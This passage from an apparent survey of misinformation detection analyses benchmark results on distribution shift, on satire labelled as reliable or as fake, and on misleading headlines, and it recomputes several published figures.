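The benchmark counts every satirical outlet as unreliable, so satire has only one correct label. MCC is meaningless on satire alone for that reason, and accuracy has to be used instead. Because the worst-genre score is the lowest of many, it will also look bad partly by chance if some genres contain only a few dozen articles, so it should be reported with the number of articles in each genre.

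### Six kinds of shift in one collection

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova built misinfo-general to test one kind of shift at a time. They started with six yearly collections from the NELA series, which cover 2017 to 2022 and contain 7.2 million articles. They removed news aggregators, duplicates, malformed texts and non-English articles, which left 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They also masked web addresses and publishers' references to themselves.

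The three researchers relabelled every publisher using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as of October 2024. An outlet counts as unreliable if the site lists it as a questionable source, a conspiracy or pseudoscience site, or satire, and as reliable otherwise. "Questionable" is the site's term for outlets with extreme bias or propaganda.

For each kind of shift, the researchers trained DeBERTa on one part of the collection and tested it on a held-out part. They gave the model only the first 512 tokens of each article and froze most of its pretrained weights, so full fine-tuning might have produced better scores. The table compares MCC on articles like those in training with MCC on the held-out kind.

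| Articles kept out of training | MCC on familiar articles | MCC on held-out articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 articles | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Least prolific publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
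| "Questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The MCC is only 0.46 even on a random split, where the test articles resemble the training articles. ISOT detectors score close to 1 on their own collection, so a collection with hundreds of publishers is much harder to classify.

The detector performed no worse on news about the pandemic. The researchers kept every article with a COVID-19 keyword, such as "lockdown" or "mask", out of training. DeBERTa's pretraining news ended in early 2019, so the subject was new to the model. They conclude that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about other events. However, the same publishers appear in both the training and test sets, so a detector that recognised types of outlet would also have done well. The result does show that new vocabulary alone is not enough to make a detector fail.

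Detectors trained on articles from any one of the years 2020 to 2022 scored between 0.45 and 0.47 on all three years, while detectors trained on later years scored only 0.26 to 0.34 on articles from 2017. The lists of publishers for 2020 to 2022 overlap by at least 80%, but the list for 2017 overlaps with them by less than 20%. Much of the apparent effect of time is therefore probably due to a change in the mix of outlets.

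Removing the least prolific publishers lowered the MCC from 0.48 to 0.37, a smaller drop than the researchers expected. They warn that the average hides poor performance on small outlets, because the most prolific tenth of publishers wrote between 40% and 60% of each year's articles. In a separate analysis by publisher, every tenfold increase in an outlet's training articles multiplied the odds of a correct label by 1.91. By that estimate, the odds of a correct label for a local site with 10 training articles are roughly a quarter of those for a national site with 1,000.

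The largest drop, from 0.56 to 0.19, came when the training set contained no right-leaning publishers. *Yesterday’s News* states that all its splits have roughly the same proportions of reliable and unreliable articles, but its scores suggest that this split is an exception. Calculated from the MCC and the F1 of each class, the share of unreliable articles was about 13% among the familiar articles and about 60% among the right-leaning ones. These estimates are rough because the published scores are averages over six years.

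The changed proportion does not explain the drop. By the same estimate, the detector caught about 46% of unreliable articles from familiar publishers but only about 15% from right-leaning ones, while its false-positive rate rose from about 2% to between 3% and 4%. A badly chosen threshold would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the detector had become worse at telling reliable articles from unreliable ones.

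The researchers attribute the contrast between conspiracy sites and "questionable" sources to what those outlets publish. Conspiracy sites are easy to spot because they discuss subjects of their own, while questionable sources imitate ordinary news. That is plausible, but questionable sources also supply about twice as many articles as conspiracy sites, so removing them left the detector with far fewer unreliable articles to learn from.

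### How far to trust the publisher labels

All of these scores use publisher-level labels, so a detector that correctly labelled a false story in a reliable newspaper would be marked wrong. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova acknowledge this and give two reasons for their choice. First, publisher-level labels allow a larger dataset, whereas small hand-labelled collections have few publishers and mostly contain the obvious falsehoods that fact-checkers pick. Second, they assume that a shift that hurts a detector's performance under publisher-level labels will also hurt it under article-level labels. If so, the benchmark can rank shifts by how much they harm detectors even if the scores are inaccurate.

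The researchers also checked whether the detector might be memorising outlets. They trained the same model to name the publisher of each article, and it reached an MCC of only 0.18. This suggests that the detector was not relying heavily on recognising individual outlets, but it could still have recognised types of outlet, such as partisan blogs, by their general style.

In another check, the researchers retrained the detector 15 times on articles from 2021, each time leaving out a different set of publishers. For most outlets, this made little difference. The significant changes mostly affected large, reliable publishers, including the BBC and CBS News, whose articles the detector labelled with less confidence when those publishers were left out of training.

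Finally, the researchers read 157 articles and judged whether each one, on its own, broke the usual norms of journalism. They found that 30 probably or almost certainly did, and 26 of those came from questionable or conspiracy sources, so the labels partly track article quality. But the benchmark labels every article from such sources unreliable, and unless these sources supplied fewer than 52 of the 157 articles, at least half of their articles had no clear fault.

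The assumption about shifts is reasonable for large effects, such as the one for right-leaning publishers, although nobody has tested it on articles with individual labels. The labels are too noisy to rank effects that differ only slightly, such as the gaps for topics (0.08) and unseen publishers (0.11). The ratings also come from a single US site, whose judgements of foreign and partisan outlets may not match those of readers elsewhere.

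### Tests across collections

Researchers have known for years that fake news detectors perform badly on collections they weren't trained on. Janicka, Pszona and Wawer (2019), in *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*, used 279 features such as readability and parts of speech, which they hoped would depend less on topic than words do. Their best detector on the Kaggle collection was 97.7% accurate there and 35.2% accurate on a set called Buzzfeed, which combines 91 of the top fake news stories on Facebook in 2016 and 2017 with 91 real ones. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate on that set. Swapped labels are an unlikely cause of the below-chance result, because detectors trained on the Buzzfeed set did slightly better than chance on Kaggle.

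*Towards universal methods for fake news detection* (2022) found a similarly sharp drop between five collections, and the best remedy it tested improved the average by only 4%. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (2023) trained six pretrained language models and six older classifiers on headlines and short statements from five datasets. The pretrained models mostly had an F1 near 50 out of 100 on datasets they had not trained on. AdaBoost, an older method that combines 50 simple rules about single words, scored at least 74.8 on two of them.

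AdaBoost's advantage may be another effect of using F1. On those two datasets, between 74% and 88% of the headlines contained none of the 50 words, so the classifier gave them all the same label. Most of the headlines were true. If the F1 is for the true class, as the size of the scores suggests, a program that labelled every headline true would have scored about 86 on one dataset and 80 on the other.

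The broadest comparison so far is the one by Dell’Oglio and colleagues, published in March 2026. They ran 12 methods on 10 English datasets, ranging from celebrity gossip to tweets about COVID-19, and put them through four tests:

- In the dataset-specific test, they trained and tested each method on the same collection.
- In the cross-dataset test, they trained on one collection and tested on each of the other nine.
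- In the mixed-training test, they trained on 100 false and 100 real items from every collection and tested on the rest.
- In the leave-one-dataset-out test, they trained on nine collections and tested on the tenth.

The table gives the median F1 across datasets for some of the trained detectors. A later section covers the three large language models in the comparison, which received only a prompt and behaved differently.

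| Detector | Same dataset | Cross-dataset | Mixed training | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.765 | 0.520 | 0.710 | not usable |
| CNN, a small neural network | 0.560 | 0.500 | 0.540 | not usable |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.805 | 0.510 | 0.770 | not usable |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.850 | 0.600 |
| MERMAID | not tested | not tested | 0.670 | 0.645 |

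The median cross-dataset score of every detector trained from scratch lies between 0.50 and 0.52, roughly what guessing would give. Fine-tuning a pretrained model hardly helps. DeBERTa scores highest on familiar data but drops by 0.33 when tested on a different collection, leaving it only slightly ahead of logistic regression.

The mixed-training scores are much better, but every test collection also supplied training items, so these scores measure how much a few examples from each collection help, not performance on unfamiliar news. With 200 labelled items from each collection, DeBERTa came within 0.015 of its median on familiar data.

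Three entries in the last column are unusable because the published table probably contains a copying error. It lists identical scores for logistic regression and BERT on all ten datasets, although the two models work very differently. A support vector machine and a network called BiLSTM also have identical scores, and the CNN's differ from theirs in a single figure. The summary medians for these five models are therefore also unreliable, so among the better detectors, only DeBERTa and MERMAID can be compared safely.

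MERMAID combines several expert networks with a router that weights each expert based on the content of the text. It scored higher than DeBERTa on eight of the ten left-out datasets, including 0.81 against 0.67 on articles rated by PolitiFact, but lower on ISOT and the COVID-19 tweets. Neither model was reliable, since both scored below 0.50 on LIAR-PLUS and on Cidii, a collection of news and posts about Islam.

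These averages also depend on the make-up of the training pool. Dell’Oglio and colleagues did not shrink the larger datasets, reasoning that a real developer would use all the available data. ISOT accounts for 44,271 of the 71,508 items in the ten datasets, so it made up 62% to 75% of the training data whenever they left out one of the other nine. Nine of the ten results for each model therefore mostly measure how well a detector trained largely on ISOT, which has the strongest shortcuts, transfers to other datasets.

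The scores are unstable, too. To check whether satire affected their results, Dell'Oglio and colleagues removed the two datasets that contain it, 812 items or about 1% of the pool, and trained again. DeBERTa's F1 rose by 0.13 on Cidii and fell by 0.09 on celebrity gossip, while MERMAID's fell by 0.15 on gossip and 0.14 on news about the Notre-Dame fire. Removing so little data should not change the scores this much, and some of the movement is probably chance. Differences of less than about 0.1 between two detectors on one left-out dataset mean little.

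### Does a change of genre do harm by itself?

A drop in performance between datasets can have many causes. Suppose a developer trains a detector on the Celebrity dataset and tests it on LIAR-PLUS. The topic changes from gossip to politics, the texts shrink from articles to single statements, and the period changes from 2016–2017 to 2007–2016. The labels also change, from fake or real gossip to six grades of truth that researchers have merged into two. The difference between the two scores is the combined effect of all these changes, and nobody can separate them using the two scores alone.

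Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge this limit but still conclude that a change of genre, meaning the form of the text, is an independent and substantial cause of failure. They put six datasets of news articles in one group and four datasets of tweets, short statements or mixed material in the other. They report that detectors consistently do better when the training and test data come from the same group.

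Their own figures do not support this. Averaging DeBERTa's cross-dataset scores over the training sets in each group gives:

| Trained on | Tested on articles | Tested on short or mixed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Article datasets | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Short or mixed datasets | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Detectors trained on short texts did slightly better on articles than on other short texts. The articles were a little easier for DeBERTa whatever it had trained on. To separate that from the harm of a mismatch, write S(a, b) for the score of a detector trained on genre a and tested on genre b:

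harm of mismatch = ½ × [S(a, a) + S(b, b) − S(a, b) − S(b, a)]

An easy test genre raises one matched score and one mismatched score by the same amount, so its effect cancels out when the mismatched scores are subtracted from the matched ones. The difference is 0.01 for DeBERTa and slightly negative for BERT and logistic regression, which did marginally better on the genre they were not trained on. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained DeBERTa five times on a single dataset with different random seeds, the standard deviation of its F1 was as high as 0.05, so none of these differences is meaningful. The same calculation for datasets about broad subjects and datasets about one event or theme gives 0.02 for DeBERTa, which is also small.

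Dell'Oglio and colleagues base the claim partly on a misread figure. They cite an F1 of 0.68 on Celebrity for a DeBERTa trained on articles, but in their table 0.68 is the average score on other article datasets after training on Celebrity.

These results do not prove that a change of genre is harmless. Almost every score in the comparison is already close to 0.5, the level of random guessing, so changing the genre as well could not lower it much. The two groups are also crude, since two of the four "short" datasets contain some articles.

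Comparisons within one collection are better at isolating a cause. All the articles in misinfo-general were cleaned the same way and labelled by the same rule, so differences in cleaning or labelling cannot explain a drop on right-leaning publishers. These comparisons still don't isolate causes completely. Small publishers tend to cover particular subjects, and in the 2022 data the test sets for unseen publishers and unseen topics overlapped by about a third more than expected by chance. A split can also change the proportion of unreliable articles, as it did for right-leaning publishers.

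To isolate the effect of genre, researchers could take hard news and entertainment news from the same outlets and years, have the same people label all the articles, and sample them so that both genres contain the same share of false stories. They would then train one detector on each genre, using the same number of articles, and test both detectors on both genres. Applying the formula above to the four scores would show how much a change of genre alone hurts performance.

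## What happens when the detector meets satire?

Researchers do not agree on the correct label for a satirical article, so the same prediction can be right in one collection and wrong in another. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova count all satire as unreliable in misinfo-general. Dell'Oglio and colleagues tested two collections that label satire "real". FakeVsSatire contains 283 fabricated articles labelled "fake" and 203 satirical ones labelled "real". Horne, a smaller collection, includes both factual and satirical articles in its "real" class.

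A tool that suppresses satire removes jokes and political comment, while one that lets it through may leave some readers misinformed. Some dataset builders avoid this choice. FakeNewsCorpus excludes satire, and Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, puts it in a separate category.

A detector's accuracy on satire depends on whether satire counts as unreliable or real. If the detector flags a share q of satirical articles, its accuracy on them is q under the first rule and 1 − q under the second. A detector that flags 7% of satire therefore scores either 7% or 93% for the same output, depending on the rule.

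### Satire that passes as reliable

The detector trained on misinfo-general passed roughly nine in ten satirical articles as reliable. *Yesterday's News* estimates its accuracy, here the share of articles it flagged, at 14.1% on right-leaning satirical outlets and 7.1% on left-leaning ones. Its accuracy was higher in every other category, with estimates from 31% to 46% for questionable sources and from 31% to 79% for conspiracy sites.

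These percentages are predictions from a statistical model, not counts of articles. The researchers calculated the detector's accuracy on each publisher and fitted a binomial logistic regression, which relates the odds of a correct label to the publisher's properties, such as its political leaning, category and number of articles in the training set. The 7.1% is the regression's prediction for a typical left-leaning satirical outlet. Predictions for such a small category are imprecise, so the difference between 7% and 14% may mean nothing, but the gap between satire and the other unreliable categories is harder to attribute to this imprecision.

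One likely cause of these low figures is the scarcity of satire in the benchmark, which has only about 27,000 satirical articles over the six years. For every satirical article in the 2022 data, there were about 44 from questionable sources and 171 from reliable outlets. A detector therefore learns what "unreliable" looks like mostly from conspiracy sites and partisan propaganda. None of the benchmark's splits held satire out of training as a category, so the figures reflect performance on a rare genre, and an entirely new one could be harder to classify.

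Satire also copies the form of news. In *Fake or Real?*, Saadany, Mohamed and Orăsan (2020) compared 3,185 articles from two Arabic satirical sites with 3,710 political articles from BBC Arabic, CNN Arabic and Al Jazeera. They listed stock phrases of Arabic journalism, such as "reported by", and measured how often each article used them relative to its length. The averages for satire and real news were almost identical (p = 0.949, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as a difference). The list came from satirical articles, so any bias should have raised the average for satire. A detector that has learned to treat the style of professional journalism as a sign of reliability will therefore pass satire as well.

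Saadany and her co-authors cite a 2018 study by De Sarkar and colleagues, which found that a single key sentence usually gives satire away and tends to come last. The misinfo-general detector read only the first 512 tokens of each article, and from 2019 onwards at least half of the articles reached that limit. It may therefore have missed the sentences that reveal some articles as satire. Nobody has tested this, and satirical articles may be shorter than average and so cut off less often.

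### Satire labelled as real

Every article in FakeVsSatire is untrue if taken literally, so the detector has to separate stories written to deceive from stories written to amuse. When Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained and tested DeBERTa on FakeVsSatire, its F1 was 0.78. When they trained it on the other nine collections instead, its F1 on FakeVsSatire was 0.60. Three zero-shot language models scored between 0.45 and 0.58 in the same two experiments.

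The labels alone could produce low scores on FakeVsSatire. A language model that recognised every untrue story and called each one "fake", which is a reasonable reading of its instructions, would get every fabricated article right and every satirical one wrong. Its accuracy would be 58%, its F1 for the fake class 0.74, and its macro-F1 0.37.

If the published scores are averages over both classes, the labels could explain the whole shortfall. A model that flagged every fabricated article and 77% of the satirical ones would have a macro-F1 of 0.58, the best zero-shot score. If the scores cover only the fake class, they are well below the 0.74 that a model would get by flagging everything. Even the best model must then have missed at least 30% of the fabricated articles, and relabelling the satire would not fix that.

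A comparison with other collections suggests that the problem lies in the labels. The table shows zero-shot F1 scores on three collections of political articles with different amounts of satire in the "real" class.

| Collection | Satire in the "real" class | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 32B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVsSatire | All of it | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Horne | 75 of 203 articles | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
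| Politifact | None | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Every model did better as the share of satire fell. The pattern is less consistent on the other portions of the data that Dell'Oglio and colleagues used in later experiments, where the ranking of the two satire collections sometimes reverses. The models still score lower on both than on Politifact, except in one test of Llama. Other differences between the collections could contribute. For example, PolitiFact's verdicts are widely available online, and some of those stories may have been in the models' pretraining data.

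The labels can explain less of DeBERTa's shortfall. Its F1 was 0.78 even when the training and test labels followed the same rule, so conflicting rules cannot explain that 0.22 gap from a perfect score. Leaving FakeVsSatire out of training lowered F1 by another 0.18. Almost all of the remaining training data followed a different rule, since the only satire labelled "real" was Horne's 75 articles among about 71,000 items. But the test articles also came from new publishers and covered new topics, so the labels account for at most about 0.2 of the shortfall. This estimate is rough because FakeVsSatire supplied only 291 training articles and 98 test articles, and five runs with different random seeds averaged 0.82 rather than 0.78.

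Detectors trained on FakeVsSatire also perform poorly on other collections. DeBERTa trained on it averaged 0.51 on the other collections of articles and 0.46 on collections of tweets, short statements and mixed material, about the same as guessing.

### Does fabricated news read like satire?

Researchers have known for years that satire is hard to tell from fabricated news. *This Just In* (Horne and Adali, 2017) compared the style, complexity and vocabulary of 75 real, 75 fake and 75 satirical articles about politics, which later became part of the Horne collection. The fake articles packed more into their titles than the real ones and had simpler, more repetitive bodies. In most respects, they were closer to satire than to real news.

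Horne and Adali trained a linear classifier on four features of the body text. It separated satire from real news with 91% accuracy, fake from real news with 71%, and satire from fake news with 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Each comparison used 150 articles, so the 67% figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, used 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked. The articles came from three mainstream, three left-wing partisan and three right-wing partisan political publishers. A classifier based on writing style distinguished partisan from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78, and satire from both with an F1 of 0.81. The F1 for fake news was 0.46.

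Horne and Adali found satire fairly easy to tell from ordinary news, and so did Potthast and colleagues. Their results on fabricated news differ, probably because of where their articles came from. Horne and Adali took real and fake articles from different outlets, so an outlet's style could help their classifier tell them apart. Potthast and colleagues had true and false articles from the same publishers, so house style was no help.

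These results help to explain why a detector can label satire as either false or reliable, depending on which examples of false news its developer chose. If the false articles in the training data come from crude fake news sites, satire will resemble them and the detector will tend to flag it. If they come from partisan outlets that imitate ordinary journalism, as most of those in misinfo-general do, satire may look more like the reliable articles.

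### Learning the joke or the publisher

Developers can avoid the label conflict by training a program to recognise satire. These programs often have very high scores, and Saadany and her co-authors reached 98.6% accuracy on their Arabic articles. But all of their satire came from two sites, so the style of those sites may account for much of that figure, even though they removed phrases that identified the source.

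For *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, Stöckl (2018) collected 63,868 German-language articles, about 4,600 of them from four satirical sites, including Der Postillon and Die Tagespresse. The regular news came from the German service of Reuters, the Austrian press agency pressetext and the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung. After deleting author names, footers and other marks of the publisher, he trained a linear classifier on words and pairs of neighbouring words.

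On a random split, the classifier was almost perfect. Stöckl then used the same method to predict each article's publisher, and it was right 98.4% of the time, so removing the visible marks had clearly not hidden the publishers. In a final test, he held out every article from Kleine Zeitung and Die Tagespresse from training and tested on them. The last two rows of the table are calculated from his published figures.

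| | Random split | Two publishers held out |
|---|---|---|
| Regular articles in the test | 11,892 | 3,361 |
| Satirical articles in the test | 882 | 1,130 |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 88.2% |
| Precision for satire | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Recall for satire | 95.2% | 75% |
| F1 for satire | 96.9% | 76.3% |
| Regular articles mistaken for satire | 0.09% | about 7% |
| MCC | 0.97 | about 0.68 |

The classifier's 88.2% accuracy on the held-out publishers makes it look better than it is, because labeling every article regular news would have scored 74.8%. The classifier missed one satirical article in 20 on the random split and one in four on the unfamiliar site. It mistook 11 of 11,892 regular articles for satire on the random split, but about 250 of the 3,361 from Kleine Zeitung.

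The test articles differed from the training data in more than their unfamiliar publishers. Without Kleine Zeitung, all the regular news in training came from agencies, so the classifier had no examples of an ordinary newspaper's writing. Both held-out publishers are also Austrian, whereas most of the training articles came from Reuters. The classifier still reached an MCC of 0.68, far above the 0 expected from guessing, so some of what it learned about satire carried over to a site it had never seen.

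Results on French news are more encouraging. Ionescu and Chifu (2021) collected 11,570 articles from two satirical and two regular news sites for *FreSaDa*. They trained classifiers on one site of each kind and tested them on the other two, with nearly equal numbers of satirical and regular articles. A classifier that used short sequences of characters was 91.2% accurate on full articles, and one built on CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, was 96.5% accurate.

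Ionescu and Chifu do not report a score for familiar publishers, so nobody can say how much the change of publisher lowered accuracy. They also chose the classifiers' settings using validation articles from the same sites as the test articles, an advantage the classifiers would not have on a truly unfamiliar site. The training and test sets each contain only one satirical site, so the result depends heavily on how similar those two sites are. Stöckl's training set contained three satirical sites, and his classifier still did worse.

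The French character-based classifier seems to have learned a mixture of genre and house style. Days of the week, months and years counted towards regular news, while vague expressions such as "plusieurs" (several) counted towards satire. Satirists have less need for exact dates, so part of this pattern is probably a real feature of the genre. But "ce matin" (this morning) counted towards satire and "mercredi" (Wednesday) towards regular news, which could reflect a newsroom's editorial rule. Hoy's ISOT detector had picked up "Wednesday" in the same way.

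McHardy and colleagues (2019) tried to train a German satire detector to ignore an article's publisher, which is one of the remedies discussed later.

### Headlines, titles and single sentences

People often meet satire as a headline in a social media feed, without the article. When Ionescu and Chifu gave their classifiers only the headlines, accuracy on the unfamiliar French sites fell to 73.9% for the character-based classifier and 67.1% for the one built on CamemBERT, which had been the more accurate of the two on full articles. This is possibly because short sequences of characters recur in almost any French text, whereas a ten-word headline may share few informative words with the headlines in the training set. An adjustment that used unlabelled articles from the new sites raised accuracy to 74.1% and 72.7%, respectively.

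Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, report higher scores on the related task of telling satire from fake news. They used 20,000 post titles from Fakeddit, averaging 83 characters. Half came from its satire category and half from its categories for misleading and manipulated content. They trained ten pretrained language models, most of them small. MiniLM, a compact model, was the most accurate, at 87.6%, and the least accurate reached 82.4%.

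MiniLM labelled 13% of the satirical titles as fake news and 12% of the fake ones as satire. RoBERTa, a larger model with almost the same accuracy, wrongly labelled only 8% of the satire but missed 17% of the fake news. An organisation that wants to avoid suppressing satire would prefer RoBERTa, although both models' error rates would change at a different threshold.

Chhetri and colleagues describe their scores as a substantial improvement on earlier work, which mostly reported accuracy between the mid-70s and low 80s. The comparison is weak because the earlier figures come from FakeVsSatire, a collection of 486 political articles. They also tested with random folds, using each fifth of their collection in turn as the test set, so posts from the same Reddit forums can appear in both the training and test data, as with Stöckl's random split. They acknowledge that the results may not carry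 over to other platforms. Because they did not test on unfamiliar sources, 87.6% is best read as an upper estimate of how well these models would do on titles from elsewhere.

Single sentences are even harder to classify. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (October 2026), Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues started with 13,873 sentences from Romanian news sites that people had labelled as satirical or factual. Neutral tags replaced the names of people, places and organisations. The researchers then generated more than 600,000 variants in which some words appear in English, German, French or Italian, imitating the way many Romanians abroad mix languages.

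In zero-shot tests, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B had a macro-F1 of 68.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had 69.5%. Older open models scored between 37% and 55%, but some of their errors were answers in the wrong format, which counted as mistakes regardless of the model's conclusion. After fine-tuning, Gemma scored 77.5% on the generated sentences and 72.6% on a subset that experts had checked. The 391 sentences in that subset are variants of at most 50 originals, so the score is less precise than it would be with 391 independent sentences.

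These figures probably understate what the same models could do with a whole article. The researchers removed names so that a model could not learn to treat every sentence about a certain politician as a joke. This was sensible, but much satire puts a real person in an absurd situation, and the same sentence about an anonymous person may not be funny or even odd. The mix of languages also makes the task harder. Still, the experiment shows that a newer language model cannot reliably recognise satire from the wording of a single sentence.

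### What the text leaves out

In September 2015, Egyptian army helicopters mistook a convoy of Mexican tourists for a terrorist target and killed 12 people. Days later, two well-known Egyptian talk-show hosts announced that the Mexican president understood Egypt's reasons. Supporters of the Egyptian government thanked him on Twitter as "Henrico Iglassios", which was not his name, and the Mexican government was furious. Saadany and her co-authors trace the story to Al-Ahram Al-Mexici, a satirical site whose name plays on that of Al-Ahram, Egypt's main national newspaper.

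Readers on the site itself had clues that the story was a joke, since the site has a parody name and openly labels its news as satire. These clues are normally outside the article's text, so a text-only detector doesn't receive them. Researchers also delete many of the clues that do appear in the text, as Stöckl, Saadany and her co-authors, and the misinfo-general team all did.

The deletions make sense for judging whether an article is true, but the outlet is excellent evidence of whether it is satire. Whether a text is satire depends largely on who published it and how they presented it, so a list of known satirical sites would settle most cases. The list fails when someone copies the text elsewhere without naming the source, as happened in Egypt.

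Copying also limits the accuracy of any text-only detector, because such a detector always gives identical texts the same label. Suppose other sites repost a satirical story word for word as real news. If the labelling rule depends on intent, the detector should pass the original and flag the reposts. If a share p of the copies in a feed are on the satirical site, the highest possible accuracy on this story is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it is 70% when 70% of the copies are on that site. A bigger model or more training articles cannot raise this limit, but information about the source can. The limit disappears if the rule counts every untrue story as false, as in misinfo-general, but the detector then has to flag the story on the satirical site as well.

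The date matters because much satire comments on the events of a particular week. Readers could recognize the Egyptian story as mockery only if they knew of the attack and of Mexico's anger. Without a date, a detector cannot link an article to the events it refers to, and a detector trained before those events has no record of them even with the date.

Readers also use general knowledge, such as the name of Mexico's president. An October 2026 experiment gives some idea of how much of this knowledge language models have. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) collected 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. They gave models articles known to be satirical, let them search the web, and asked them to name the real person, event or habit that each article mocked and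 to explain the joke. They did not ask the models to detect satire. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers from 1 to 5.

Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 for naming the target, and about half of their answers received the lowest grade. They often restated the article's invented characters and events as fact, which would be a more serious error in an assistant answering questions about the news. On 100 of the Australian articles, two much stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged between 4.1 and 4.5. These two mostly answered without searching, so they either knew the background or could infer it from the article.

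Gemini's grades for naming the target are reasonably trustworthy. Three of the researchers graded 50 answers themselves, and their grades agreed well with one another and correlated with Gemini's, although Gemini was stricter. The open models also identified the type of narrator in a satirical article more accurately for The Onion than for the Betoota Advocate. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models may be more familiar with American satire, but with only one site per country, the difference could equally come from the sites' styles or subjects.

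The high scores of the GPT-5.6 models show that a language model can have the knowledge that a word-count detector or a small fine-tuned classifier lacks. The experiment did not test whether these models would recognise satire without being told, because every article was satirical and the instructions were written on that assumption. A fair test would mix satirical, fabricated and factual articles about the same events, all published after the models' training data ends.

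## What happens when only the headline misleads?

A misleading headline gives the wrong impression of an article whose every sentence may be accurate, unlike satire, which is untrue throughout. A headline can do this in at least three ways, and each needs a different detection method.

### Three headlines for one article

Imagine a short local news report. Inspectors tested the tap water in 400 homes and found lead above the legal limit in three of them. All three have lead pipes from before 1950. The water leaving the city's treatment works contained no lead, and the utility will replace the pipes by June. An editor could put any of these headlines above it:

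| Headline | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Treatment works blamed for lead in city's water" | The article contradicts it, because the water left the works free of lead |
| "City's tap water breaks legal limit for lead" | It omits that this applies to three homes in 400, all with old pipes |
| "Inspectors tested 400 homes' tap water. You won't believe what they found" | It withholds the finding, so people have to click to learn it |

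Omissions are the hardest to define, because every headline leaves something out. Rony, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models (LLMs)*, give the example "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer". The article attributes the risk to very hot drinks in general, so someone who read only the headline might switch from tea to equally hot coffee.

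*Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, by Goel, Green and colleagues, discusses a Washington Post headline from November 2022, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths", which was true but suggested that the vaccine did not work. In a city of a million people where 800,000 had been vaccinated, and the vaccine cut the risk of dying of covid from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, there would be 80 deaths among the vaccinated and 60 among the unvaccinated. Vaccinated people would make up 57% of the deaths even though the vaccine had cut their risk by two thirds. The newspaper later changed the headline.

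Clickbait is a loose term for headlines that use curiosity to attract clicks. Park, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *BaitWatcher* that whether a headline is clickbait depends only on the headline, while whether it is incongruent, meaning that it does not match its article, depends on both texts. A headline can be both, as in their example "You Wouldn't Believe What Happens If You Do Yoga", above a text that mainly advertises a yoga course. If the article had described the effects of yoga, the headline would still have been clickbait but not incongruent.

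### Why a detector of false articles passes them

In the South Korean news collection that Park and colleagues built, the average headline has about 14 tokens and the average body 514, so the headline makes up less than 3% of an article-level detector's input. Most of the headline's words also occur in the body. Verma's word-count detector gives each word a value of 1 + ln(count), multiplied by a factor for the word's rarity. If "lead" appears four times in the body, adding it once more in the headline raises its value by only 9%, because 1 + ln 4 becomes 1 + ln 5 and the rarity factor stays the same.

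Publisher-level labels don't account for the headline either. Goel and colleagues criticise these labels for hiding how true information from reliable outlets can support false beliefs.

Better labels would not be enough for a simple model, because the task requires comparing the headline with the body. Suppose headline h₁ is "Treatment works cleared over lead", headline h₂ is "Treatment works blamed for lead", and bodies b₁ and b₂ report the matching findings. A detector should pass (h₁, b₁) and (h₂, b₂) and flag (h₁, b₂) and (h₂, b₁).

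Now suppose that a logistic regression receives the headline and the body as separate word counts. Its score for a pair is S(h) + S(b), where each S is a sum of word weights, and it flags scores above a threshold t. To flag both mismatched pairs, it needs

S(h₁) + S(b₂) + S(h₂) + S(b₁) > 2t

and to pass both matched pairs, it needs

S(h₁) + S(b₁) + S(h₂) + S(b₂) ≤ 2t.

The left-hand sides are the same sum, so no weights can satisfy both conditions. The model needs at least one feature that depends on the headline and the body together, such as how many words they share. BERT and similar models can relate words in the headline to words in the body, but training on labels for whole articles does not reward them for doing so.

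### Does the article agree with its headline?

The first Fake News Challenge, a competition that Pomerleau and Rao organised in 2017, turned the comparison into a task called stance detection, in which a program receives a headline and an article body and chooses one of four labels. For the headline "Hundreds of Palestinians flee floods in Gaza as Israel opens dams", the correct label is *agrees* for a report of the evacuation that blames the dams, *discusses* for one that gives the Palestinian account along with Israel's denial, *disagrees* for one built around the denial, and *unrelated* for one about an Apple product.

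The organisers used articles from Emergent, a rumour-tracking project where each article came with a headline summarising its stance. They paired these headlines with other articles on the same rumour, and created the unrelated class by randomly matching headlines and articles from different topics. This produced 75,385 pairs from 2,587 articles. About 73% of the pairs are labelled "unrelated", 18% "discuss", 7% "agree" and 2% "disagree".

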